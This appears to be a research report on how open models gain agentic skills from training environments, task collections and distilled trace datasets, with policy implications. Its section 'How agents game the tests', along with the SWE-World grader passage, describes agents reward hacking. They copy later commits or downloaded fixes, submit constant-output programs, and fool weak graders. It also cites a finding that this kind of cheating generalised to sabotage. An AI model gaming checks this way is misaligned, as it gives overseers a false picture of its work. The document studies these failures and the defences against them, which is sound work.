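All of these models had seen other models' reasoning, in deliberately written examples or in web text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* is the best evidence that a model can learn to reason without this exposure. Microsoft pretrained the base model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, used no synthetic text at that stage and tried to remove AI-written pages from its sources. The model had seen no reasoning traces when reinforcement learning began. Microsoft trained three specialist models this way, one for science and mathematics, one for agentic coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them. The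 final model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, another test of software repair.

A rule that kept all reasoning traces and trajectories secret would therefore not prevent a company like Microsoft from building a capable agent, but it could slow down smaller groups. Microsoft used about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for pretraining and ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. Microsoft AI describes distillation as the faster way to acquire capabilities, but avoided it because it expected a model that learned for itself to keep improving for longer.

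The reports differ in how much they leave for an outsider to supply:

| Report | What the developer published | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | Weights, the data-generation method, the reinforcement learning formula and some code | The generated tools and tasks, the training data and most of the training code |
| *GLM-5* | Weights, code, the order of stages and descriptions of the data sources | The training data |
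| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Weights, the task-generation method and the types of training data | The 800,000 tasks, the company's private examples and its system for running attempts |
| *MAI-Thinking-1* | Network designs at several sizes, tests of design choices and the reinforcement learning recipe | A comparable corpus, part of which Microsoft licensed, and the environments |

The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, likewise lists weights for Kimi K2 but only part of the training code and no training data. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), an academic project on small agents, criticizes Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and several similar models for coming without their synthetic agent data or a detailed account of how to make it. The missing detail kept the project's researchers from building on that work. Developers have thus been fairly open about formulas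 and stages but much less open about tasks and examples, which probably took more work. One difficulty, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (July 2026), is that simple methods of building environments silently let through some that never run the intended tests.

The estimated pretraining compute of all four models is also below the reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in Aguirre's proposal. Using the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each for V3-Base and Kimi K2, and about 7 × 10²⁴ each for GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1. These figures exclude reinforcement learning, which adds to the total.

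### Klear-AgentForge

In *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), Wang, Zhang, Fu and colleagues at the Chinese video company Kuaishou set out to supply the missing details. They started from Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single good graphics card. They wanted one agent that could repair software, solve programming exercises and use tools on behalf of customers.

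The team spent most of its effort on about 2.4 billion tokens of examples for supervised fine-tuning. For software repair, it took 12,000 artificial bugs from a public dataset and had stronger models try to fix them, using an existing scaffold of about a hundred lines with an added text-editing tool. The team kept about 66,000 examples in which a stronger model had produced a complete repair. Discarding the repairs that failed the tests made almost no difference, so at this scale the small model seems to have learned mainly how to approach a repair.

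The team then ran reinforcement learning separately for tool use, programming exercises and software repair. It used GRPO with DAPO's looser clipping and no KL penalty for drifting from the reference model, and kept only exercises that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Finally, the team merged the three models by combining the changes that training had made to their weights. ByteDance had published DAPO in March, and another company was using its methods in an agent recipe within the year.

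| Model | SWE-bench Verified | τ-bench, retail | τ-bench, airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-8B assistant, without reasoning traces | 8.0 | 35.7 | 12.0 |
| Klear after supervised fine-tuning | 38.2 | 54.8 | 32.0 |
| Klear, final | 39.4 | 56.7 | 41.5 |

(τ-bench tests whether an agent handles customer requests correctly by making the right changes to a shop's or airline's database.)

Imitation produced nearly all of the improvement in software repair. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 38.2% to 40.4%, and merging lowered it by a point. Reinforcement learning helped more with airline requests, where it and the merge together added 9.5 points. The same kind of fine-tuning took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 55.2% on SWE-bench Verified, so a bigger base model helped far more than reinforcement learning did. Both DAPO and Klear started from Qwen models, so neither result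 shows how well the methods would work on a base model with different pretraining.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the same examples to an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long reasoning traces, and almost all its scores fell to zero. The model wrote so much before each action that it ran out of space before finishing a task. So a published recipe for training a reasoning model won't necessarily produce a working agent, even from the same base model.

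Claude Sonnet 4 scored 67.0% in the same scaffold, far above Klear's small model, which therefore had much to learn from stronger models. Klear's dependence on such models also matters for regulation, because the team names few of the models that generated its training examples. A regulator applying Aguirre's rules could not work out Klear's total compute from the published recipe.

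## Public environments for training agents

For Klear, Kuaishou used 12,000 software bugs that another team had already published. Public collections now hold tens of thousands of tasks that an agent can attempt and a program can grade. They partly make up for the tasks that companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba did not release.

### One task, from issue to reward

Suppose an open-source calendar program crashes on 29 February. A user reports the crash in an issue (a public description of a problem), and a volunteer later submits a fix, along with tests that cover it. An environment builder can turn this episode into a training task with five parts:

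1. a copy of the project's files (its repository), frozen at the last commit, or saved version, before the fix;
2. the issue, which tells the agent what to repair;
3. a container, an isolated workspace with the operating system, programming language and libraries that the project needs, usually made with a program called Docker;
4. two sets of tests, of which the fail-to-pass tests fail until someone repairs the crash, while the pass-to-pass tests already pass and have to keep passing;
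5. a grading program that turns the test results into a reward.

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and 0 otherwise. With three fail-to-pass tests and 200 pass-to-pass tests, an agent that stops the crash but breaks one old feature passes 202 of the 203 tests and gets a reward of 0.

The agent does not see the new tests. In the setup described in *FrogNano* (2026), the grading program discards any changes the agent made to the test files, adds the new tests and runs them along with the existing ones.

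The builder keeps the volunteer's fix as a reference for checking the task. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) accepted a task into their OpenSWE collection only if its tests failed without the fix and passed with it. Passing this check doesn't prove that the tests match the issue. In one of their examples, the issue asks for a check of a full 40-character identifier, but the tests expect only its first seven characters, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

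### How agents game the tests

Containers often hold the project's whole history, including commits made after the frozen one. An agent can list the later commits, find the volunteer's fix and copy it. Reinforcement learning encourages this, since a copied fix earns the full reward. In an experiment in *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters looked at later commits in about 5% of attempts at training step 10 and in 99% by step 200. Looking at them added 0.30 to its average reward.

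Cutting off the internet doesn't stop the agent from reading later commits, since the history is already on the container's disk. Before training starts, *Arctic-SWE* deletes every pointer to the later commits and then the commits themselves. Song and colleagues instead disabled two commands that display the history. Their method is simpler, but it also keeps the agent from reading older commits, which is a normal part of debugging.

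Agents find other routes to the answer. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models recovered missing functions from leftover build files and from a second copy of the source code. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at the company General Reasoning that used 147 sets of tasks. In 60 of the sets, the agent received some form of the reference answer, most often in a test report, an error message or the data attached to a tool's output. After the team removed later commits from OpenSWE's containers, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The team then limited the addresses each container could reach with a filter that ran outside the container, where the agent could not change it.

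Some tasks reward programs that don't do what was asked, even when no answers leak. One task asked for a program that runs WebAssembly, a low-level code format. A program that printed "error" for every input scored 75% as much as the best honest attempt. In another task, an agent had to write a database server in Rust, but its Rust program only started a server written in Python. General Reasoning changed its scoring so that giving the same answer for every input earns about zero, and it now inspects the source code and the build as well as the program's behaviour.

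The company made 305 fixes in all and had trouble with nearly every public environment it used. A newcomer who downloads the same files gets less than the task counts suggest, at least until someone publishes repaired versions, which General Reasoning plans to do. Weak checks can also affect how a trained agent behaves. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that models trained in coding environments where they learned to cheat went on to other misconduct, including sabotage.

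Similar leaks inflate benchmark scores. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the public containers for SWE-Bench Pro exposed later commits, and that removing those commits lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 57.5% to 50.6%. *Arctic-SWE* describes the containers for SWE-bench Verified as clean, but *Maco-RL* reports that a model retrieved a fix from their commit history too. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes that OpenAI has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified because of contamination. Scores on this benchmark are still useful for comparing models that different teams trained from the same base model, but they probably overstate how well an agent would do on new problems.

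### How the supply grew

Early collections used a handful of well-known projects. Later builders automated the slowest step, which is getting an unfamiliar project to install and run. The counts below come from Fu et al. and Song et al.

| Collection | First published | Tasks | Repositories | Source of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2024 | 2,438 | 11 | Real issues |
| R2E-Gym (commonly used part) | 2025 | 4,578 | 10 | Past commits, with issues written by a model |
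| SWE-rebench | 2025 | 21,300 | 3,500 | Real issues, collected automatically |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 2026 | 32,700 | 2,700 | Real issues in several programming languages |
| OpenSWE | 2026 | 45,320 | 12,800 | Real issues in Python projects |

SWE-smith (2025) has even more tasks than OpenSWE, about 59,000 according to Ivison, Yin and colleagues in *Tmax* (2026). Its builders planted bugs in working code, so a single container can serve many tasks. Song and colleagues used 14,103 of these tasks, which needed only 114 containers. OpenSWE offers more variety because it covers far more projects.

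Fu and colleagues built OpenSWE from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. They kept those that came with an issue and changed more than the tests. One AI agent searched each repository for installation instructions, a second wrote the instructions for building the container, and a third wrote the test script. A fourth read the results and sent errors back for correction. All four used DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model. The system processed about 572,000 pull requests in two weeks on 64 machines and turned 8% of them into working environments. This cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment. Few university groups could pay that, but any of them can now download the environments and the code that produced them.

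The team spent another $576,000 to have GLM-4.7, a model from Zhipu AI, attempt the tasks and to select the most useful attempts. It kept successful attempts only from tasks that GLM-4.7 had solved once or twice in four tries. The team then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 base models on the remaining trajectories, about 13,000 from 9,000 environments. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and the 72-billion-parameter model solved 66.0%.

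Fu and colleagues also trained the same models on trajectories from SWE-rebench. In the same scaffold, the smaller model scored 50.2%, 12 points below its OpenSWE score. The larger model scored 63.4%, less than 3 points below its OpenSWE score. Training on both collections raised the larger model's score to 68.0%. This evidence is weaker because GLM-4.7 may have copied some of the solutions from which the Qwen models learned. The team discarded trajectories containing a command that downloads new commits, but Zarov and colleagues found that the later fixes were already inside OpenSWE's containers.

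Each doubling of the number of training steps raised scores by roughly the same number of points. The correlation between score and the logarithm of training steps was between 0.88 and 0.97 for the four combinations of model and scaffold, and none had levelled off by the end. However, training went through the data five times, so later steps partly repeated earlier examples. The trend is therefore good evidence that longer training on this data helps, but weaker evidence that doubling the number of environments would produce the same gain.

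The training also improved scores outside software. On MATH-500, which consists of competition mathematics problems, the smaller model's score rose from 58.0% to 66.2% and the larger model's from 60.4% to 72.6%. Both gained about 5 points on SciBench, which covers university science problems, but almost nothing on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge. Fu and colleagues attribute the gains to practice in planning and working step by step. But they compared the trained models with base models, which are bad at answering questions of any kind, so fine-tuning on other good examples from GLM-4.7 might have produced some of the same gains.

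### Mining, inventing and simulating

Mining real repositories, as OpenSWE does, produces realistic tasks, but most candidates are unusable, often because old software no longer installs. Two other methods avoid this problem. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) introduces SWE-Playground, which has models invent entire projects. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) has a model predict what a program would do instead of running it.

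| | OpenSWE | SWE-Playground | SWE-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Mining | Inventing | Simulating |
| Source of tasks | 12,800 real repositories | 28 projects written by models | 16,600 newly collected real tasks, plus earlier collections |
| Feedback | Real tests | Real tests, for most tasks | Predicted test results |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, 32-billion-parameter model | 62.4% | 31.2% | 55.0% |

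In SWE-Playground, a model proposes a command-line project that doesn't rely on existing libraries for its main work. It divides the project into tasks, each about the size of one pull request. One agent writes the tests for a task, then another writes the code. The system restores the original tests before grading in case the second agent has edited them. To make repair tasks, an agent later plants bugs in the finished projects.

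Zhu and colleagues collected 704 trajectories this way. Training on them raised their larger model from 7.0% to 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified, less than the 40.2% that SWE-smith's model reached with about 5,000 trajectories. Their model did better than SWE-smith's at writing tests that reproduce a bug (18.1% against 13.8%) and at building a library from scratch (10.4% against 7.5%). Inventing projects is a promising way to add kinds of work that GitHub issues rarely cover, but it is unproven at scale, since the team used only 28 projects and did no reinforcement learning. The generated tests were also so strict that the team had to let the agent read them.

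SWE-World keeps real files, so an agent can search and edit code as usual. When the agent runs a program, one model predicts the output, and when the agent submits a repair, a second model writes a test report and decides whether the repair passed. This lets SWE-World use projects that no longer install. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,700 trajectories from the simulation, and it scored 52.2%. A model fine-tuned on the same number of trajectories from real containers scored 51.4%, so the simulation was about as good for collecting examples.

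The simulation is less accurate when an agent relies on it directly. One agent solved 68.4% of the benchmark with real feedback and 60.2% with the best simulator. The best simulated grader agreed with the real tests only 77% of the time. Sun and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a weaker grader that produced a verdict without reasoning first. After about 20 steps, the agent learned to submit short, invalid repairs that this grader accepted. SWE-World also depends on real environments, because both simulators were trained on recordings of real containers in R2E-Gym, SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench. The simulators also require the correct fix for each task, which is hidden from the agent.

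### Terminals, browsers and scientific code

A terminal environment gives the agent a small Linux machine and a job to do on it, such as extracting figures from log files, instead of a broken repository. Models can write these tasks in bulk because the tasks don't require a real project. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-stage process for doing this. A model writes a task and a hidden record of the correct outcome, then builds a container and tests its starting state, then writes tests for the final state. Finally, OpenAI's o3 model tries the task 16 times, and the system discards the task if every attempt fails. About half the candidates failed this check, which left 3,255 tasks. Training on them raised the best model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a difficult set of command-line tasks checked by people, from 1.1% to 6.7%.

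Ivison and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, released TMax, a collection of 13,565 terminal environments, about three times as many as *SETA* (2026) offers. The tasks vary in subject, difficulty and type of check. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed every task and rewrote the faulty ones. It flagged 76.4% for tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for giving away the answer. Training on the repaired tasks raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6%. Training on the unrepaired tasks raised it to 27.3%, about three-quarters of that gain.

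In another experiment, the same small Qwen model wrote, reviewed and repaired 3,100 tasks. Training on these also raised its score to 27.3%. Ivison and colleagues suggest that setting a problem is often easier than solving it, as with a sudoku. The result also weakens the case for restricting only environment files, because a group with a modest open-weight model and a published method for writing tasks could make a usable set itself. It would still have to pay for the training. The team used eight machines with Nvidia H100 chips for one or two days per run, and estimates that running the containers on a commercial service would add about $3,150.

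*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the cost of running containers with a free program that starts, monitors and shuts down thousands of them at once, whatever tasks they hold. The team, from Microsoft Research and two universities, estimates that running 128 containers for 240 hours would cost $673 on spare cloud capacity, compared with $7,078 from a commercial host. It also used Orchard to train agents for software repair, web browsing and office work. The browsing agent has only 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 2,600 tasks. It completed an average of 68.4% of tasks across three benchmarks. Builders are also creating environments for specialised fields. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides 2,812 tasks made from 27 scientific programs, including simulations of plasmas and oceans.

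Each of these projects once had its own way of starting a task and reporting a reward, which made environments awkward to share. Several organisations have tried to fix this. Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, where users can upload and download environments. General Reasoning runs a similar service, OpenReward, which supplied the 147 sets of tasks for Avalon-M1. Meta and Hugging Face started OpenEnv, a common set of commands for acting in an environment and resetting it. Nvidia publishes NeMo Gym, a toolkit for building environments and connecting them to training software.

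Environment counts are hard to compare because builders use "environment" in two ways. In OpenSWE and TMax, every task is a separate environment. In OpenReward, an environment is a set of related tasks, so 147 environments contain about 2.2 million tasks. General Reasoning built most of the 147 and had not yet released its new environments in November 2026. Its training run used only about 30,500 of the tasks, so the number of tasks probably did not limit the run at this scale.

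### Old environments, new models

An environment contains no trained model, so users can later use it with a better model without rebuilding the tasks. General Reasoning, for example, used the 2024 environment SWE-Gym to train a base model that Nvidia released in 2026. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) credits TMax as instrumental to its training work.

The TMax experiments suggest that older tasks can still improve newer models. Ivison and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 12 other collections with the same method, and the tasks from Endless Terminals raised its score from 20.5% to 28.4%. The best model in the original Endless Terminals project had reached only 6.7% on a slightly earlier version of the benchmark, but most of that gap comes from the better starting model. Existing trajectories seem to lose their usefulness faster than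 tasks, since fine-tuning on them lowered Qwen3.5's scores by as much as 10 points.

Environments become less useful for training when their tasks are too easy for the model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 92% of a sample from Endless Terminals on its first attempt. A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, so Ivison and colleagues had to generate up to seven times the minimum number of attempts to fill a batch with useful ones from that collection. Training on their own tasks barely improved a stronger Qwen3.6 model with 27 billion parameters, which went from 43.6% to 43.9%. Builders can keep an environment useful for longer by making its checks stricter. For example, some TMax tasks require a program to reach a set accuracy, such as 95%, and a builder can raise that figure without writing a new task.

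A regulator who measured how much a collection of environments adds on the day of its release could get a misleading answer. Hard tasks might add nothing for a group whose model always fails them, then add a great deal a year later, once the group can download a better base model. If developers stopped releasing weights, the old environments would still work, but such gains would depend on someone pretraining a new base model from public text.

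## Published datasets of reasoning traces and agent trajectories

A group that downloads a dataset of reasoning traces or agent trajectories can fine-tune a student model on it without running any environments. Someone else has already paid to generate the attempts, usually with a stronger model than the group's own.

### From tasks to a trained student

Builders generally work in five steps.

1. They choose tasks, such as competition problems for a reasoning dataset or software bugs for an agent dataset.
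2. A teacher model attempts each task, often several times, and a program records everything it writes. For an agent, the record also includes the result of every command.
3. A filter discards bad attempts. It may compare the final answer with an answer key, run a project's tests, or simply drop attempts that ran out of time.
4. The builders remove duplicates and any task that also appears in a benchmark, usually by searching for long runs of identical words. Without this step, a student could score well because it had seen the questions. The search can miss a question that someone has reworded or translated.
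5. The student trains on what is left, learning to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. In an agent dataset, the training program usually skips the command results, since the student needs to learn what to type and not what the computer will print.

Some builders skip the check for success in step 3, which made almost no difference for Klear's small model.

### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

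Suppose the task is to count the zeros at the end of 100! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100). If the training example contains only the answer, 24, the student model has to produce it immediately after the question. It can do this by memorising the number, which won't help if the question is about 1,000! instead.

A reasoning trace gives the steps that lead to an answer, such as the number of zeros at the end of 100!. Each zero needs a factor of 2 and a factor of 5, and there are more than enough 2s, so counting the 5s is enough. Twenty of the numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 5, and four of those are multiples of 25, which contribute a second 5 each, for a total of 24. A student model can learn to predict each step from the ones before it, and the same steps work for 1,000!.

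The training formula reflects this difference. For a question *x* and a target text of *T* tokens, supervised fine-tuning reduces

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the *T* tokens and *p* is the probability that the student gives to the correct next token. A one-token answer contributes one term, while a trace of 3,000 tokens contributes 3,000. The student also learns to write out its working, which gives it more computation to use on each new problem.

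An agent's trajectory shows what to do after a mistake, which a finished repair does not. *OpenCUA* (2025) tested this with agents that operate a desktop computer. It reports that adding long, reflective reasoning to about 17,000 trajectories significantly improved a 7-billion-parameter model, mainly because the model got better at correcting errors.

Longer trajectories also contain more text, so their advantage could come from more training. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, checked this by building two training sets of about 145 million tokens each. One contained only trajectories with at least five turns (a turn is one message or action by the model), and the other was a random sample with more but shorter trajectories. Even with the amount of text held equal, the student trained on longer trajectories averaged 18.0% across three benchmarks, compared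 with 14.5% for the other.

### Reasoning datasets, from a thousand examples to a million

DeepSeek used the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's third stage to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.6% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning on the same base model had reached only 47%, so training on a stronger model's outputs worked much better for a model of this size. DeepSeek did not release the examples, and other groups began making their own.

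Two of those groups found that a very small set could be enough. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 questions and kept 1,000, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote the traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and raised a Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score rose to 56.7% when the researchers kept the model working by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, only one more correct answer out of 30 than the chosen 1,000 gave without the added "Wait". Training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave 36.7%.

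For *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 817 examples selected for especially clear and detailed reasoning, and it scored 57.1%. When they instead trained it on 100,000 problems with ordinary short solutions, it scored 6.5%. This is strong evidence that long traces are more useful for training than conventional worked solutions, although the two datasets also contained different problems.

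For *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose data, then published 1.2 million examples in mathematics, programming and science.

| Dataset | Examples | Teacher | Student | Mathematics score | Examples published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 set | About 800,000 | Mostly a partly trained R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% (AIME 2024) | No |
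| *s1* | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 56.7% (AIME 2024) | Yes |
| *LIMO* | 817 | Several, including R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.1% (AIME 2024) | Yes |
| *OpenThoughts* | 1.2 million | QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53% (AIME 2025) | Yes |

The *OpenThoughts* student model scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2025 than DeepSeek's student of the same size. An open project had thus improved on DeepSeek's dataset within months, without access to it. In the project's experiments, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on the benchmarks. Sampling 16 answers to each question was a good way to get more data. Discarding answers that failed a check didn't help significantly, as with Klear.

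### Software trajectories without running the software

Agent datasets usually cost more to make, because the teacher needs a working container for each task. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia avoided most of that cost. They had noticed that strong models can repair many bugs just by reading the code. Their teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, solved 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified without running the projects' code and 69.6% when allowed to run it.

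For SWE-ZERO, the first part of the dataset, the teacher worked in the same plain sandbox on every task. It could search and edit files but couldn't run the project or its tests. It produced more than a million attempts. Filters removed those in which it broke the rule against running code, made no change, edited a test file or misused its tools. The team kept two attempts for each of 150,000 pull requests, 300,000 in all, without checking whether the repairs worked.

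The second part, SWE-HERO, contains about 13,000 trajectories collected in real containers that earlier projects had published. The team kept unsuccessful attempts here too because the set was small.

Ludwig and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on the two parts in order. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 57.5% on SWE-bench Verified after the first part and 62.2% after both, compared with 55.7% when trained on the second part alone. The first part helped even more on a benchmark in other programming languages, raising the final score from 30.8% to 44.1%, although all the trajectories were in Python.

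The result matches OpenSWE's 62.4%, and Ludwig and colleagues didn't have to build any environments of their own. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different Qwen2.5 variants, teachers and scaffolds. Still, a rule that restricted only environments would leave this method largely available, since SWE-ZERO needs little more than public code, bug descriptions and a capable teacher.

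### OpenThoughts-Agent

Most agent datasets focus on one kind of task. Raoof and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *OpenThoughts*, studied what makes an agent broadly capable. They ran more than 100 ablations, experiments in which they changed one step of the process and kept the rest fixed. In a typical ablation, they generated 10,000 trajectories, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on them and tested it on three software and command-line benchmarks. Each training run took 160 GPU-hours.

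| Step | Better choice | Score | Weaker choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | SWE-smith's planted bugs | 18.8 | Simple operating-system tasks from an older dataset | 2.0 |
| Mixture | Best four sources | 18.2 | Best source alone | 16.7 |
| Rewriting tasks | None | 15.6 | Best rewriting method | 15.3 |
| Selecting tasks | Those on which GPT-5 writes most | 17.4 | Random | 14.1 |
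| Teacher | GLM-4.7 | 18.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 11.9 |

(Scores are averages over the three benchmarks, in percent. They are comparable within a row but not between rows.)

The source of the tasks mattered most. The team compared 95 sources, and some of the best were not obvious. Questions from an online forum about Tezos, a cryptocurrency, ranked third. A mixture did better than the best source alone because different sources helped with different kinds of work. Planted bugs helped most with software repair, while questions from a forum for computer enthusiasts helped most with command-line work.

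GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five teachers on these benchmarks, but the student learned least from its trajectories. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, so the trajectories may have left out much of what the student needed. The teacher's style may also have been harder for a small model to imitate. In either case, a regulator can't judge a dataset by how capable its teacher was.

Running the teacher more often on the same tasks stopped improving scores after about 32,000 trajectories. Adding more sources didn't reliably help, and using 16 instead of four lowered scores. The team finally had a model rewrite the 997 Tezos questions into more than 21,000 variants. Rewriting had not helped at 10,000 examples, but at 100,000 it let scores keep rising.

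The finished dataset has 100,000 trajectories. Training on it raised Qwen3-32B's average across seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. The best earlier model with open data, Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-32B, averaged 40.9% after training on 264,000 examples. The new model scored 12 points higher than Nemotron-Terminal-32B on SWE-bench Verified but 15 points lower on a test of work with medical records.

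The team also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning after imitation. With 10,000 trajectories and 5,000 reinforcement learning tasks, it averaged 27.9% on the seven benchmarks, slightly more than the 27.4% it reached with 100,000 trajectories and no reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without any trajectories lowered its score on a 100-problem sample of SWE-bench Verified from 5.3% to 1.0%. Trajectories and environments therefore help more together than separately, at least for a model that rarely succeeds on its own.

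Short programming exercises with automatic tests ranked 85th among the 95 sources for imitation but first among eight for reinforcement learning, so a good source for one method can be a bad source for the other.

### New ability or existing ability

Researchers disagree about what student models learn from small sets of traces. Ye and colleagues argue that pretraining has already given a modern model the mathematics it needs, and that a few hundred good examples show it how to use that knowledge. Others think the traces teach reasoning skills that the student didn't have.

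The best evidence that the examples draw out abilities a model already has comes from *LIMO*. Ye and colleagues gave the same examples to an older Qwen model of the same size with weaker pretraining, and it scored only 9.2% on AIME 2024. The newer model scored 57.1%, so its result must owe a great deal to its pretraining. The small effect of wrong answers in *OpenThoughts* and Klear also supports this, since a student that was learning facts or solutions from the examples should do worse when many of them are wrong. Ludwig and colleagues also found that the gains from SWE-ZERO came fastest at the start. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 42.1% with data from 4,000 pull requests and 49.1% with data from 150,000.

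But the slow later gains are also evidence that examples teach a model new abilities. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to a score 15 points above *LIMO*'s, and Raoof and colleagues' student models were still improving at 100,000 trajectories. If examples only drew out abilities a model already had, it should stop improving once it had learned to work in the right way.

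A more direct test is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If the original model solves a problem even once in 100 tries, it arguably already had the ability, and training only made it reliable. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* compares training methods in this way. Reinforcement learning improved a model's success on a single attempt more than distillation did, while distillation more efficiently extended the range of problems the model could solve in several attempts. This suggests that traces can teach a model new abilities. The test is less reliable on benchmarks such as AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, because a model with hundreds of attempts will get some answers right by luck.

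For agents, the two explanations are harder to separate. Qwen3-8B solved 5.3% of the software sample in Raoof and colleagues' usual scaffold, but 13.2% of the full benchmark in the scaffold where it scored highest. So some of what it later learned from trajectories was probably how to use unfamiliar tools.

Both views are probably right about different datasets. A thousand traces mostly teach a model to work at length and check itself, while several hundred thousand seem to add skills as well. If so, restricting small datasets would achieve little, because anyone with a reasoning model could produce a thousand traces in a day, and most of the result depends on the base model. Restricting large agent datasets would make more sense, because they take more money and testing to make and pass on more of the teacher's ability.

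### Closed teachers and terms of service

Distillation is a normal technique that companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Many developers of open-weight models allow anyone to train on the outputs, as DeepSeek explicitly does in its licence for R1. Ludwig and colleagues used an open-weight teacher and took their tasks from projects with permissive licences. They also removed email addresses and access tokens before publication.

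Datasets made with closed models differ because those models' terms of service commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that unauthorised distillation often breaks such terms or a model's licence.

Terms of service are a contract between the developer and the customer. The developer can close the customer's account or sue for breach, but someone who later downloads the dataset hasn't agreed to those terms. Copyright may not help the developer much either, since it is unsettled whether anyone owns text that a model wrote. An open licence on a dataset therefore doesn't prove that the builder was entitled to publish it, and any terms the builder broke don't necessarily bind the dataset's users.

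Developers can protect themselves better by hiding the traces entirely. Early reasoning research, including *s1*, used Gemini's visible traces, which Google then hid. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says Google likely did this because it feared distillation.

Closed models can also influence a dataset without generating any of it. GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, generated the trajectories in OpenThoughts-Agent, but the team used the length of a small GPT-5 model's responses to decide which tasks to repeat most often.

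### Unauthorised collection

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's outputs through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges and attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, tool use and agent reasoning. Anthropic based the attributions on account data that outsiders can't examine, and it competes with all three companies.

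These numbers are hard to compare with the sizes of public datasets because one trajectory can take dozens of exchanges. If each exchange was one turn and each trajectory took 40 turns, as is typical in SWE-HERO, 13 million exchanges would make about 325,000 trajectories. SWE-ZERO is roughly that size, but its trajectories came from a weaker teacher.

In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six China-based companies of distilling US models, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI) to the three Anthropic had named. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

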